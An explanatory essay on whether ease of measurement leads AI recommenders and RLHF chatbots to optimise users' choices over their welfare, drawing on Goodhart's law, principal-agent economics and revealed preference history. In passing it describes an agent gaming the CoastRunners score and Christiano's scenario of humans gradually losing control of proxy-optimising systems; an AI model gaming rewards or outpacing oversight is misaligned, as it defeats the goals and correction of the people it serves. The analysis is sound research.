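# Does ease of measurement push AI training toward what people choose rather than what is good for them?

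## What does it mean to train AI toward a notion of human good?

Developers train chatbots and recommender systems, which pick the videos and posts for a feed, to increase a recorded quantity called a training signal, usually clicks, watch time or ratings. None of these is the same as welfare, or well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Some researchers suspect a measurability bias, a tendency to optimise what is easy to record instead of the intended goal. Judging whether they are right requires some idea of what "good for a person" means, and philosophers and economists give conflicting answers.

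### Five notions of good

A person opens a video app at 11 p.m., meaning to watch for half an hour, and puts the phone down at 2 a.m. The next day she is tired and wishes she had gone to bed earlier. Was staying up to watch good for her?

Revealed preference is what an observer infers that a person wants from what she chooses or does. If a woman watches videos for three hours at night when she could have gone to bed at any point, the night went well by that standard. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers revealed preference as one possible target for AI and counts the system's access to the data as an advantage. But Gabriel also points out that many different sets of wants would produce the same behaviour. The woman may have loved the videos, dreaded the morning or lost track of time. Her choices can also conflict. If she sets a screen-time limit at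 breakfast, that choice suggests she wants to watch less.

Stated preference is what a person says she wants or values when asked, and it depends a lot on the question and the time of day. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Meta asks some viewers of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, "How well does this video match your interests?" and offers five possible grades. At 1 a.m. our viewer might honestly give every video top marks, but at lunch she would state a different preference, saying that she regrets staying up.

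Informed preference is what the viewer would want if she were rational and knew the relevant facts. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, use a similar idea, considered preference, which is what people would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Under those conditions the viewer would probably go to bed, though someone with no work in the morning might still choose the videos. Because this choice is hypothetical, someone has to infer it, and Gabriel notes that the inference applies a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, raises a deeper worry that a perfectly rational version of the viewer might have such different interests that the real woman would be indifferent to getting what that version wants.

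Subjective well-being is people's own reports of how happy or satisfied they are, which researchers collect by survey. The results depend on the period people are asked about. Someone who stays up late may report a good mood at midnight and a bad one the next afternoon, while one short night will hardly change how she rates her life as a whole. Enjoyment and a good life can also each occur without the other. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy, and a person scrolling with a bag of snacks, who may enjoy it while knowing that it does them no good. The paper defines well-being more broadly than mood or satisfaction, to include a person's longer-run functioning and life outcomes, such as less regret and better relationships.

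The remaining notion is a list of objective goods, things that make a life go better whether or not the person asks for them. Gabriel's list includes physical health, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Lost sleep counts against the night, and any Portuguese grammar she learned from the videos counts in its favour, but the list provides no way to weigh one against the other. Autonomy is also on the list, so an app that locked her out at midnight would protect her health but reduce her autonomy.

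### How a training signal shapes a system

A recommender uses people's past behaviour to rank items. The app logs what each user does with each item. Engineers fit a model to estimate how likely a given user is to take each kind of action on a given item, and they correct it where its estimates differ from what users went on to do. When someone opens the app, the system retrieves candidate items, scores and sorts them, then adjusts the order for other requirements such as variety. The app logs the user's reactions to that feed, and engineers use them in the next round of fitting.

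The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes its version. Documentation that X (2026) released in May lists fifteen predicted actions, including a like, a reply, a click, time spent on the post and a report to the moderators, and combines them in one formula:

Final score = Σᵢ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

P(actionᵢ) is the estimated probability that this user will take action i on this post, and the weight is a number in the code, positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's account of changes to the code, a like had a weight of 0.708 in December 2026 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a "not interested", and another has a 5% and a 0.01% chance. Counting only these two actions, the posts score about 0.015 and 0.030, so the second goes higher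 in the feed although it is half as likely to get a like.

That sum doesn't include how the user feels the next morning. If the late-night viewer watches to the end, the model learns that people like her watch to the end at that hour. Ranking systems can use other signals, though. Lazar and colleagues describe the typical score on large platforms as a weighted sum that also includes survey-based signals of quality and scores from policy classifiers, which flag content that may break the rules. Engineers can rank by anything they can predict, but what they can predict depends on what someone has recorded for many users and many items.

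The standard method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A chatbot starts out as a model that has learned to continue text. Developers have it write two or more answers to the same prompt, and paid raters following written instructions mark the one they prefer. The developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that preferred ones rank above rejected ones. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and updates to the chatbot make high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these new answers, so the method scales. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) lists variants, including direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and methods that take the feedback from another AI system.

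Suppose the viewer asks a chatbot at 2 a.m. whether one more video can hurt. One answer reassures her, and another tells her to leave the phone in the kitchen. A rater picks between them in a minute or two and never learns how she slept. The rater is paid to judge answers to someone else's question by following a rulebook, so the pick is only loosely a "revealed preference". Like the click, it is made long before anyone could know whether the answer helped.

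### What the data cost

Each notion of good calls for different records. The entries below are rough orderings, and a particular company could beat them.

| Notion of good | Data that bear on it | Money | Delay | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Clicks, watch time, purchases, deleted apps | Almost nothing per record; the app logs them anyway | Seconds | Habit, impulse and a lack of options look like desire |
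| Stated preference | Survey answers about an item, declared values | Low, plus some of the users' patience | Seconds to days | Few people answer; wording and timing sway them |
| Informed or considered preference | Choices after a warning or a pause; later regret | Moderate to high; often takes an experiment | Hours to months | Analysts must model a choice nobody made |
| Subjective well-being | Repeated surveys of mood and life satisfaction | High; takes follow-up of many people | Days to years | The rest of a person's life moves the answers |
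| Objective goods | Sleep records, health outcomes, test scores | High; takes outside data and consent | Days to years | Many causes; no agreed weights |

Easily collected data can be unreliable. According to Meta's own figures, reported in Social Media Today, Reels recommendations matched users' "true interests" only 48.3% of the time before the company used survey answers to rank them, and more than 70% of the time afterwards. "True interests" here still means stated preferences about videos, which don't measure welfare. Li cites two decision experiments in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

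More data solves part of this problem because random slips, such as a thumb landing on the wrong video, cancel out over millions of records. But a habit of staying up too late biases the record in the same direction every night, so more data only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Surveys have their own problems. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) identifies sparse data and bias as the difficulties to overcome.

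Delay causes a different problem, which engineers call credit assignment. If the viewer reports in March that she sleeps badly, and she has watched four thousand videos and had sixty conversations with a chatbot since January, it is unclear which of them the training procedure should mark down. Anderson and colleagues put this problem near the centre of their case about chatbots. They argue that comparison labels are cheap to collect, whereas the outcomes that matter in someone's life arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training uses measurable proxies instead.

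### The claim, link by link

Versions of the worry have been around for some years. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave it a very general form, in which a society with powerful machine learning pursues easy-to-measure goals at the expense of harder-to-measure and more important ones. The version at issue here is narrower, and it joins three statements:

1. Data on choices are easier to record than data on welfare.
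2. That ease is why developers train on choices.
3. Systems trained on choices serve what people choose at the expense of their welfare.

Writers on the subject often don't separate the claim that something is easy to measure from the claim that this is why it is used. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of 715 X users, says, "Engagement is easy to measure, so the platforms use it". Engagement means recorded actions on an item, such as clicks, comments and watch time. These are clearly easy to measure, but the claim that platforms use them for that reason is about motives and needs its own evidence.

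Each of these statements could be false while the others are true. For example, welfare could become as easy to record as clicks. Anderson and colleagues hold that validated questionnaires can already measure several of the delayed outcomes they care about, and a phone that tracked sleep as easily as clicks would narrow the gap further. Even then, developers who still believed that welfare data were hard to collect might keep training on clicks, and users might keep losing sleep. For now the gap looks real, even in research. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a digital well-being campaign, found evidence that the recommender's learning reversed the campaign's intended effect and raised engagement. The experiment measured behaviour and did not establish the effect on welfare.

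Alternatively, choice data may be easy to record and bad for users to train on, but developers may use them for reasons that have little to do with ease. A company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to maximise it even if it could measure users' welfare perfectly and without effort. Anderson and colleagues themselves point to usage-based pricing and to targets for retention (whether users come back). Developers may also act on principle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise a "preferentist" approach, on which an AI system serves a person properly when it satisfies that person's preferences as far as it can. A developer who holds that view trains on preferences because they seem the right target.

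Training AI on what people choose may also not harm their welfare. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives a reason to expect harm, because it argues that behavioural signals, especially in fast feeds, disproportionately reflect quick, emotional reactions. But choices also carry information about what is good for people, sometimes a great deal. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, states that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, though it models only choice. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, compared with a bestseller list. Economists ordinarily estimate consumer surplus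 from choices, so this result will not reassure someone who doubts that choices track welfare.

The claim about AI training is more specific than the truism that every metric is imperfect. It predicts errors in a particular direction, toward what people choose and away from what is good for them, because choices are easier to measure. Other metrics can fail for different reasons. Gabriel recounts the case of an artificial agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score, and that circled endlessly, collecting points, without finishing the race. The score was a bad proxy, but no human choice stood in for anybody's welfare. A sleep tracker that mistakes lying still for sleeping is imperfect too, but not because easily collected data crowded out data that is harder to collect. If recommenders sent people to bed too early about as often as they kept them up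 too late, the claim would be false, even though their metrics would still be imperfect.

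## Why would the signal that is easier to record become the training target?

A developer who wants only to improve users' lives and earns nothing from their clicks could still end up training on clicks. Training requires a large number of records that are available quickly, contain little noise, and can each be tied to a particular item or answer. Records of choices meet these requirements much better than records of welfare do.

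### What a training procedure needs

Recorded choices become the training target partly because they are plentiful. A recommender has to estimate how each user will react to each item, and a user who scrolls past forty videos leaves forty records without answering any questions. If the company interrupted her forty times to ask how each video had affected her life, she would soon stop using the app.

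Speed matters because companies learn by trial, usually through A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the recorded outcomes. According to *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023), teams at large technology companies routinely try an idea on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks before reviewers decide whether to launch it to everyone. A team that waits two weeks for each result can run 26 tests in a row in a year, but it could run only two if it waited six months each time to learn about users' health or friendships.

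A change's effect on the signal also has to be large enough to stand out from the noise. Many companies judge success by a "north star" metric, such as retention or the number of people who open the app each day, but this metric is often too insensitive for everyday decisions. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains that most changes to a subscription service affect retention so little that only a very large experiment could detect the effect, so analysts watch engagement instead. Chou, who works at Netflix, reports that in 15 of its A/B tests, about 60% of the versions tried had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays, which the programme valued more. Plays are choices too, so the pull toward the easier signal exists even between two measures of choice, before welfare is considered.

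Finally, a bad month of sleep can't be attributed to one video the way a click can, which is known as the credit assignment problem. An A/B test avoids part of this problem because it compares everyone who got one version with everyone who got the other, so nobody has to know which video caused the harm. But the test gives one number per version, and a ranking model needs one per item. A company with an excellent welfare survey could therefore use it to choose between two versions of an app and still train the ranking model in both on clicks.

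Sensitivity has a price. Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, and found that the more often a metric showed a significant effect, the less closely it tended to track the long-term north star, which was daily active users. They then combined several metrics into a proxy that balanced the two properties, and it did well. In over 500 later experiments it was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. When daily active users changed significantly in the long run, the proxy picked up the change 72% of the time, against about 40% for the short-term north star, and it never pointed significantly the wrong way. (In other analyses it did so in less than 1% of experiments.)

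A good proxy is possible if a company can check it against the real goal. Zito and colleagues could do that because they had recorded their goal, daily active users, in every experiment. A company that has never measured welfare can't check whether clicks are a good proxy for it.

### A precise metric with a bias

An example with invented numbers shows why a sensible analyst might prefer a metric she knows is wrong. A company compares two versions of an app to learn how much better off the new one leaves its users. It has a choice metric, such as watch time converted to a welfare scale, for a million users of each version. It also has a welfare survey, which far fewer people answer. On both measures, individual users vary by one standard deviation (SD), the unit researchers use to compare effects on survey scales.

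The survey is unbiased, but the choice metric overstates the new version's benefit by a fixed 0.03 SD. A bias that inflated both versions' scores equally would cancel out in the comparison, so this one must come from something the new version does more of, such as starting the next video automatically.

Statisticians often judge an estimate by its mean squared error, which is the square of its bias plus its variance. The difference between the averages of two groups of n people has a variance of 2/n here, so:

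Choice metric: 0.03² + 2/1,000,000 ≈ 0.0009

Survey with m responses per arm: 2/m

The two are equal when m is about 2/0.03², or roughly 2,200. With fewer responses, the biased metric is more accurate on average.

Beating the choice metric is also a low bar. Chou gives the standard formula for the number of people an experiment needs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

n = 2(z + 0.84)² × variance / effect²

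At the usual significance threshold (z = 1.96), detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people per arm, and detecting one of 0.01 SD takes about 157,000.

| Survey responses per arm | Typical error of the survey (SD) | Typical error of the choice metric (SD) | Chance the survey detects 0.05 SD | Chance the survey detects 0.01 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 12% | 4% |
| 2,200 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 38% | 5% |
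| 6,300 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 80% | 8% |
| 157,000 | 0.004 | 0.030 | Over 99% | 80% |

If only one user in a hundred answers, the company must show the survey to 630,000 people per arm to detect the larger effect and nearly 16 million to detect the smaller. The median experiment in Chou's data had about 5 million users per arm and the largest about 25 million, so a company of that size could occasionally run such a survey, leaving fewer users for other tests. Most companies couldn't, and platforms have reported that their own well-being surveys are too noisy for routine use. The effect of a single video would be even harder to detect. If one video changed someone's sleep by 0.001 SD, a test would need sleep reports from about 16 million people per arm.

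More choice data reduces the variance of the choice metric but not its 0.03 bias. If the new version makes no difference to welfare, an analyst who relies on the choice metric will wrongly declare an improvement about 10% of the time with 1,000 users per arm, about 56% of the time with 10,000, and almost always with a million. In Chou's simulations, larger experiments likewise produced more false positives for anyone who relied on an imperfect proxy alone.

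Chou proposes deciding by a weighted average of the proxy and the north star, with more weight on the north star as the experiment grows. With fewer than about 2 million users per arm, the best average for the Netflix data puts all its weight on clicks. At 5 million it splits the weight almost evenly between clicks and plays, and at 25 million it puts about 90% on plays. Tripuraneni, Richardson and D'Amour (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, also conclude that the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. But if an analyst had to pick just one metric, clicks gave better decisions than plays at every size in Chou's data. The easier metric can therefore keep its advantage even in large experiments where the goal, like plays, is also a kind of choice.

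So a well-intentioned developer can reasonably train on users' choices when she has little data on their welfare. By the same reasoning, she should collect more welfare data and rely on it more as it accumulates. If a company with hundreds of millions of users never does this, the statistical argument is probably not the only reason.

### What selection adds

An A/B test compares two versions. A ranking system picks from thousands of videos, and picking the best of many makes errors in the metric more harmful. Write the score of each video as

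metric = welfare + error

where welfare is how much the video helps the person who watches it, and error is everything else that moves the score, such as a cliffhanger ending. A high score can come from either. The top scorer among many videos is therefore likely to have a large error as well as fairly high welfare.

How much welfare should the platform expect from a video with a given score? The straight line that best predicts welfare from the metric has the slope

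slope = (Var(welfare) + Cov(welfare, error)) / Var(metric)

Var is the variance, the square of the SD. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when error tends to be high where welfare is low.

If welfare and error are independent and normally distributed, with SDs of 1 and 2, the slope is 1/5. The top scorer out of 1,000 videos will, on average, score about 7.2 points above the mean, of which 1.4 are welfare and 5.8 are error. The viewer gets a better video than she would by chance, but the platform overestimates the benefit fivefold, and she gets less than half of the 3.2 points she would get if it could rank by welfare directly.

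The slope turns negative when Cov(welfare, error) is less than −Var(welfare), or equivalently when the correlation between welfare and error is below −SD(welfare)/SD(error), which is −0.5 in this example. At a correlation of −0.6, the top scorer out of 1,000 leaves the viewer about 0.4 SD worse off than a video picked at random. This could happen on a real platform if the videos that are hardest to stop watching also do people the least good. Noise unrelated to welfare can flatten the slope but can't reverse it, however large the noise is.

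The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The one above, where selecting for the metric also selects for error, is called regressional. In the other three, the relation between metric and goal breaks down at extreme values, the metric never caused the goal, or other people game the metric, as creators do when they learn which thumbnails get clicks.

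The example assumes a bell curve, which is a mild assumption. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the metric further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are. With a long tail, the highest scores come mostly from these very large errors, and a system that searches harder finds more of them.

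The same argument applies to welfare surveys, because they have errors too. If a platform ranked videos by how happy viewers said they were afterwards, it would also select for videos that put people in a mood to give high ratings. To conclude that choices are a worse target than survey answers, one has to show that choices have larger errors or conflict with welfare more often.

### What the formal models assume

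Economists studied a human version of this problem well before anyone trained a recommender system. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

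In the model, an employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured performance. The worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which she can't. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how steeply the cost of each task rises with effort on that task. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The bonus should be smaller when the test is noisier. But the numerator also shrinks as the two tasks draw more on the same hours, even if the test is perfectly accurate. It can fall below zero, in which case the employer should penalise high scores.

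Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality is measurable and whose care and courtesy are not. They assume that a job done with no care is worthless, that the contractor finds an hour of work equally burdensome however he spends it, and that he will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Under these assumptions, the best contract of this type is a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all of his effort to punctuality. On a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he can follow the owner's wishes. Some firms' practices fit this prediction. At the time, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit, perhaps because a bonus would have led them to run down the business.

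The employer in this model foresees the distortion and keeps the bonus small, so ease of measurement alone doesn't make her reward only what she can measure. She would do that if she didn't care about the other task, or if she underrated it, as experiments on people's attraction to numbers suggest she might. An AI developer has no exact counterpart to the fixed wage, because a system without a training signal doesn't improve. But the developer can stop optimising early or limit what the system may do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers rely on restrictions of this sort when they can't easily judge the work.

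Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, extend the employer's problem to machines. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also draws this connection. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can write only some of them into a machine's objective. She always wants more of every attribute, but they all draw on shared resources, so past some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. The machine pursues its objective as far as it can.

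Their main theorem needs two more conditions. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. This holds regardless of which attributes she left out or how the machine optimises.

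Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and quality in the objective. Total utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

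Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and quality, the total rises until it peaks at 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and quality end up at about 7.1 each, and the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start. Designers who ran an A/B test early, while the total was still rising, would get a misleadingly good impression of the system.

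Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work. If the machine can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain on its objective is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can regularly revise the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, as long as the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than she can react.

The second remedy resembles how companies adjust the weights in a ranking formula. But the person in the model can see every attribute and knows how much she values it, and her only difficulty is writing it all down. A company that can't observe community well-being doesn't know when to revise the weights. The model also assumes shared resources, but a better search function might raise both clicks and welfare for years before the two began to compete.

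*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) reaches a more hopeful result by considering what clicks don't record, which is how much a user values what she picks. In its model, a platform shows a user two items at each visit, and she picks the one that is best for her or leaves. Popular items have the same basic value for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small share p of users and −1 to the rest, an average of zero. Each item's value also varies at random. The platform doesn't know at first which users are the niche fans. Engagement is the number of visits on which the user picks something, and utility is the total value she gets.

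If p is small enough, always showing two popular items maximises engagement. When the basic value of a popular item is 1, a user shown two of them picks something on about 84% of visits. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers that to about 76% for nearly everyone. A fan of the niche item picks something almost every time, but that raises her rate by only 16 points, and she is one user in a hundred or a thousand. With p at 1%, she values the niche item at 99, but the platform records one click, just as it would for a popular item worth 1.

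Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that explores. It starts by showing one item of each type, keeps doing so for users whose choices suggest they are fans, and switches everyone else to popular items. The results depend on the platform's patience, δ, the weight it gives to the next visit relative to the present one.

| Patience (δ) | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
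| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

These are changes relative to always showing popular items, for a very small share of fans. As δ approaches 1, the exploring policy comes close to the best possible result on both engagement and utility. Exploring makes a few early visits worse, but fans benefit from then on.

Even a platform that never measures welfare can therefore avoid most of this loss, using choices alone, if it offers enough variety to find out what people love. A company that cared only about maximizing clicks would still refuse to do this, but one that cared even slightly about its users or its reputation would give up very little engagement by doing it. Besbes and colleagues found a similar conflict between engagement and utility in simulations where tastes varied more smoothly and the platform knew none of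 the values in advance. The conflict appeared when few users liked niche items, and exploring again reduced engagement only a little.

The result assumes that users always pick what is best for them. The platform's mistake is to count their choices without learning how much each one matters to them. Someone who watches until 2 a.m. and regrets it doesn't fit the model, and Besbes and colleagues leave such inconsistent preferences to future work. More variety would help her find better videos, but it wouldn't necessarily lead her to stop watching earlier.

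### Christiano's argument and the replies

In AI safety, the best-known statement of the idea is a 2019 essay by Christiano, who argues that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure". In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Institutions are already better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure, and machine learning widens this gap by making trial and error far more powerful.

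Christiano expects people to notice bad proxies and fix them at first. He fears that the whole system will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and that fixing it will also be left to trial and error with measurable goals.

His list of easy and hard goals suggests that better surveys would not fully solve the problem. He counts improving someone's reported life satisfaction as easy to measure, and helping that person live a good life as hard. A company that replaced clicks with a good well-being survey would remove one source of bias. But a system that searched hard enough for ways to raise the survey answers could still find some that don't improve anyone's life.

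Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later made parts of the argument more exact. Their theorem describes a similar decline, in which a fixed proxy helps at first and then does harm. Their condition that the machine must not outpace the person corresponds to Christiano's fear about complexity. Neither the theorem nor the essay shows that companies will leave a bad objective in place.

Much of the disagreement is about that last point. Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, doubted that a long, slow decline was stable. He expected people with fairly well-behaved AI to use it to build better AI and to reverse problems such as click maximisation on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to do so, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had said that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.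 He had also said that the period of decline could look brief to an onlooker. Another objection is that schools and police forces have long chased bad targets, and people have often noticed and changed the targets.

Meta's use of survey answers to rank Reels partly supports both sides. The company noticed that its proxy was poor and improved it, as Shulman would expect, but the survey answers it added are also an easy-to-measure goal.

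## Why did economists come to judge welfare by what people choose?

In the nineteenth century, economists usually used "utility" to mean the satisfaction a person feels. By the 1950s, most used it to mean a number that summarises a person's choices and is higher for the options she picks than for those she rejects. Many still treated that number as a measure of her welfare. Economists had no advertising to sell, so profit can't explain this change, though it might explain why a technology company uses clicks. We can see from their published arguments how much of the change ease of measurement explains.

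### From feelings to purchases

People have long argued for taxing the rich to help the poor on the grounds that each extra pound brings a person less satisfaction than the one before, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total satisfaction. Robbins (1932), in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected that this compares the feelings of two different people. If A insists that he gets more satisfaction from his last pound than B does, and B insists on the opposite, asking them can't show who is right, and a blood test would only tell us about their blood. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claimed that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste did, a claim that others could call hateful but couldn't show to be false.

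Robbins accepted introspection as one source of evidence. He thought economists could check claims about the demand for pork partly by introspection, and partly by asking people what they would buy or watching them in the market. But he objected to comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

By 1938, economists had largely stopped trying to measure satisfaction in units. They used numbers only to rank goods by preference, so 1, 2, 3 served as well as 1, 4, 9. That year, the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that even this theory kept "vestigial traces of the utility concept", because it still relied on assumptions about how people would trade one good for another. He questioned why introspection should reveal those trade-offs if it couldn't reveal utility. He proposed to start instead from what people buy at given prices.

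His main requirement was consistency. Suppose a woman spends her leisure budget on films and books. Bundle A is six films and two books, and bundle B is two films and four books.

| Week | Price of a film | Price of a book | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | £2 | £3 | £18 | £16 | A |
| Second week, consistent case | £4 | £2 | £28 | £16 | B |
| Second week, inconsistent case | £1 | £4 | £14 | £18 | B |

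In the first week she pays £18 for A when she could have had B for £16, so she reveals a preference for A. If films then become expensive and she buys B for £16, this doesn't contradict her earlier choice, because A now costs £28 and she may be unable to afford it. But if she pays £18 for B when A costs only £14, she does contradict it. She breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, the rule that someone who buys A when she could have afforded B must never buy B when she could have afforded A.

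Samuelson's rule compares two bundles at a time. A stronger version also forbids longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. According to *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006), economists generally agree that Hendrik Houthakker completed the programme in 1950 by proving that revealed preference theory is logically equivalent to the theory of utility as a ranking. Economists could therefore keep the mathematics of utility without assuming anything about feelings.

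The theory is harder to test than the table suggests. A woman who switches to B may be inconsistent, her tastes may have changed, or she may want a rest from films. Sen pointed out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that there had been very few systematic tests of consistency in everyday behaviour. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory impossible to refute, some who thought it refutable but so far unrefuted, and some who thought it plainly false.

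### What drove the change

Samuelson's complaint was about observation, since economists had records of purchases but not of feelings. Ian Little, a British economist, made the same case in 1949, in a passage that Martins reproduces. He called the new approach "scientifically more respectable" because it could explain consistent behaviour without referring to anything except behaviour.

This explains why economists studied choices, but not why they judged welfare by them. An economist who stops studying feelings because she can't observe them has narrowed her subject, but she can still predict the price of pork. She shows measurability bias if she then uses what people buy as a measure of how well off they are. Fanciullo writes that equating preference, choice and welfare makes welfare measurable, and that this "may also be the only motivation" for equating them.

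Robbins was cautious for a different reason. He wanted to keep value judgements out of economics. He held that economists could say what a policy would do and whether it wasted resources, but not whether its aims were good. For example, if a government wants to satisfy consumers' demand as fully as possible, economists can usually call a tariff on wheat uneconomical. But if the government wants a secure food supply in case of war, the tariff isn't uneconomical just because it makes consumers poorer.

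Robbins did not think better measurement could establish what ought to be done. Even if people's satisfactions could be compared, and economists had shown that a policy increased the total, he argued that it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to carry out the policy. He likewise held that "Equilibrium is just equilibrium", so showing that a free market satisfies demand better than any alternative does not prove that the result is desirable.

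A wish to avoid value judgements can't justify judging welfare by choice, because saying that people are better off when they get what they choose is itself a value judgement. This caused trouble for the "new welfare economics" of the following years, which tried to assess policies without comparing people's satisfactions, for instance by approving any change that some people prefer and nobody opposes. *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics* (2008) concludes that the separation Robbins wanted between ethics and economics conflicted with that school's basic assumptions. It also rejects his case for the separation, arguing that economists can grant that "ought" doesn't follow from "is" without accepting so strong a conclusion.

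The remaining motive is the liberal belief that people are the best judges of their own good. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, defends people's choices as a reasonable guide to what they value. It criticises Sen for holding that people in oppressive circumstances may adapt by lowering their expectations, so that their choices understate what would be good for them. For example, a wife who never asks for a share of the household's money may have stopped imagining that she could get one. The paper's concern is who would decide what she really wants if her choices were not the guide.

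This belief takes two forms that are easy to confuse. The first is a factual claim that people usually know what will benefit them, which good welfare data could confirm or refute. The second is that people have a right to decide for themselves even when they are wrong, which no data could refute. Robbins had some sympathy with the second form. He thought a free market gave people who valued liberty much of what they wanted, but he refused to treat freedom of choice as an ultimate good.

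Economists stopped studying feelings largely because feelings were hard to measure, but that only partly explains why they came to judge welfare by people's choices. If someone had invented a reliable gauge of satisfaction in 1932, Samuelson would have lost his main complaint. Robbins would still have denied that its readings could settle what governments should do, and many liberals would still have objected to using them to overrule a person's choices.

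### Choices made for other reasons

Sen first objects to how economists define utility. If they define a person's utility as whatever number fits her choices, a person who chooses consistently maximises her own utility by definition. Sen notes that this is equally true of a single-minded egoist, "a raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant. The word "utility" still suggests personal benefit, but the definition doesn't show that people benefit from what they choose.

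Sen argued in 1973 that judging welfare by choices presumes both too little and too much: too little because we can also learn what people want or what is good for them by asking them, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be just one. In his best-known statement of the problem, reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that economists give a person a single ranking and expect it to represent his welfare, his interests, his idea of what should be done and his actual behaviour. Sen wrote that a man with no use for distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

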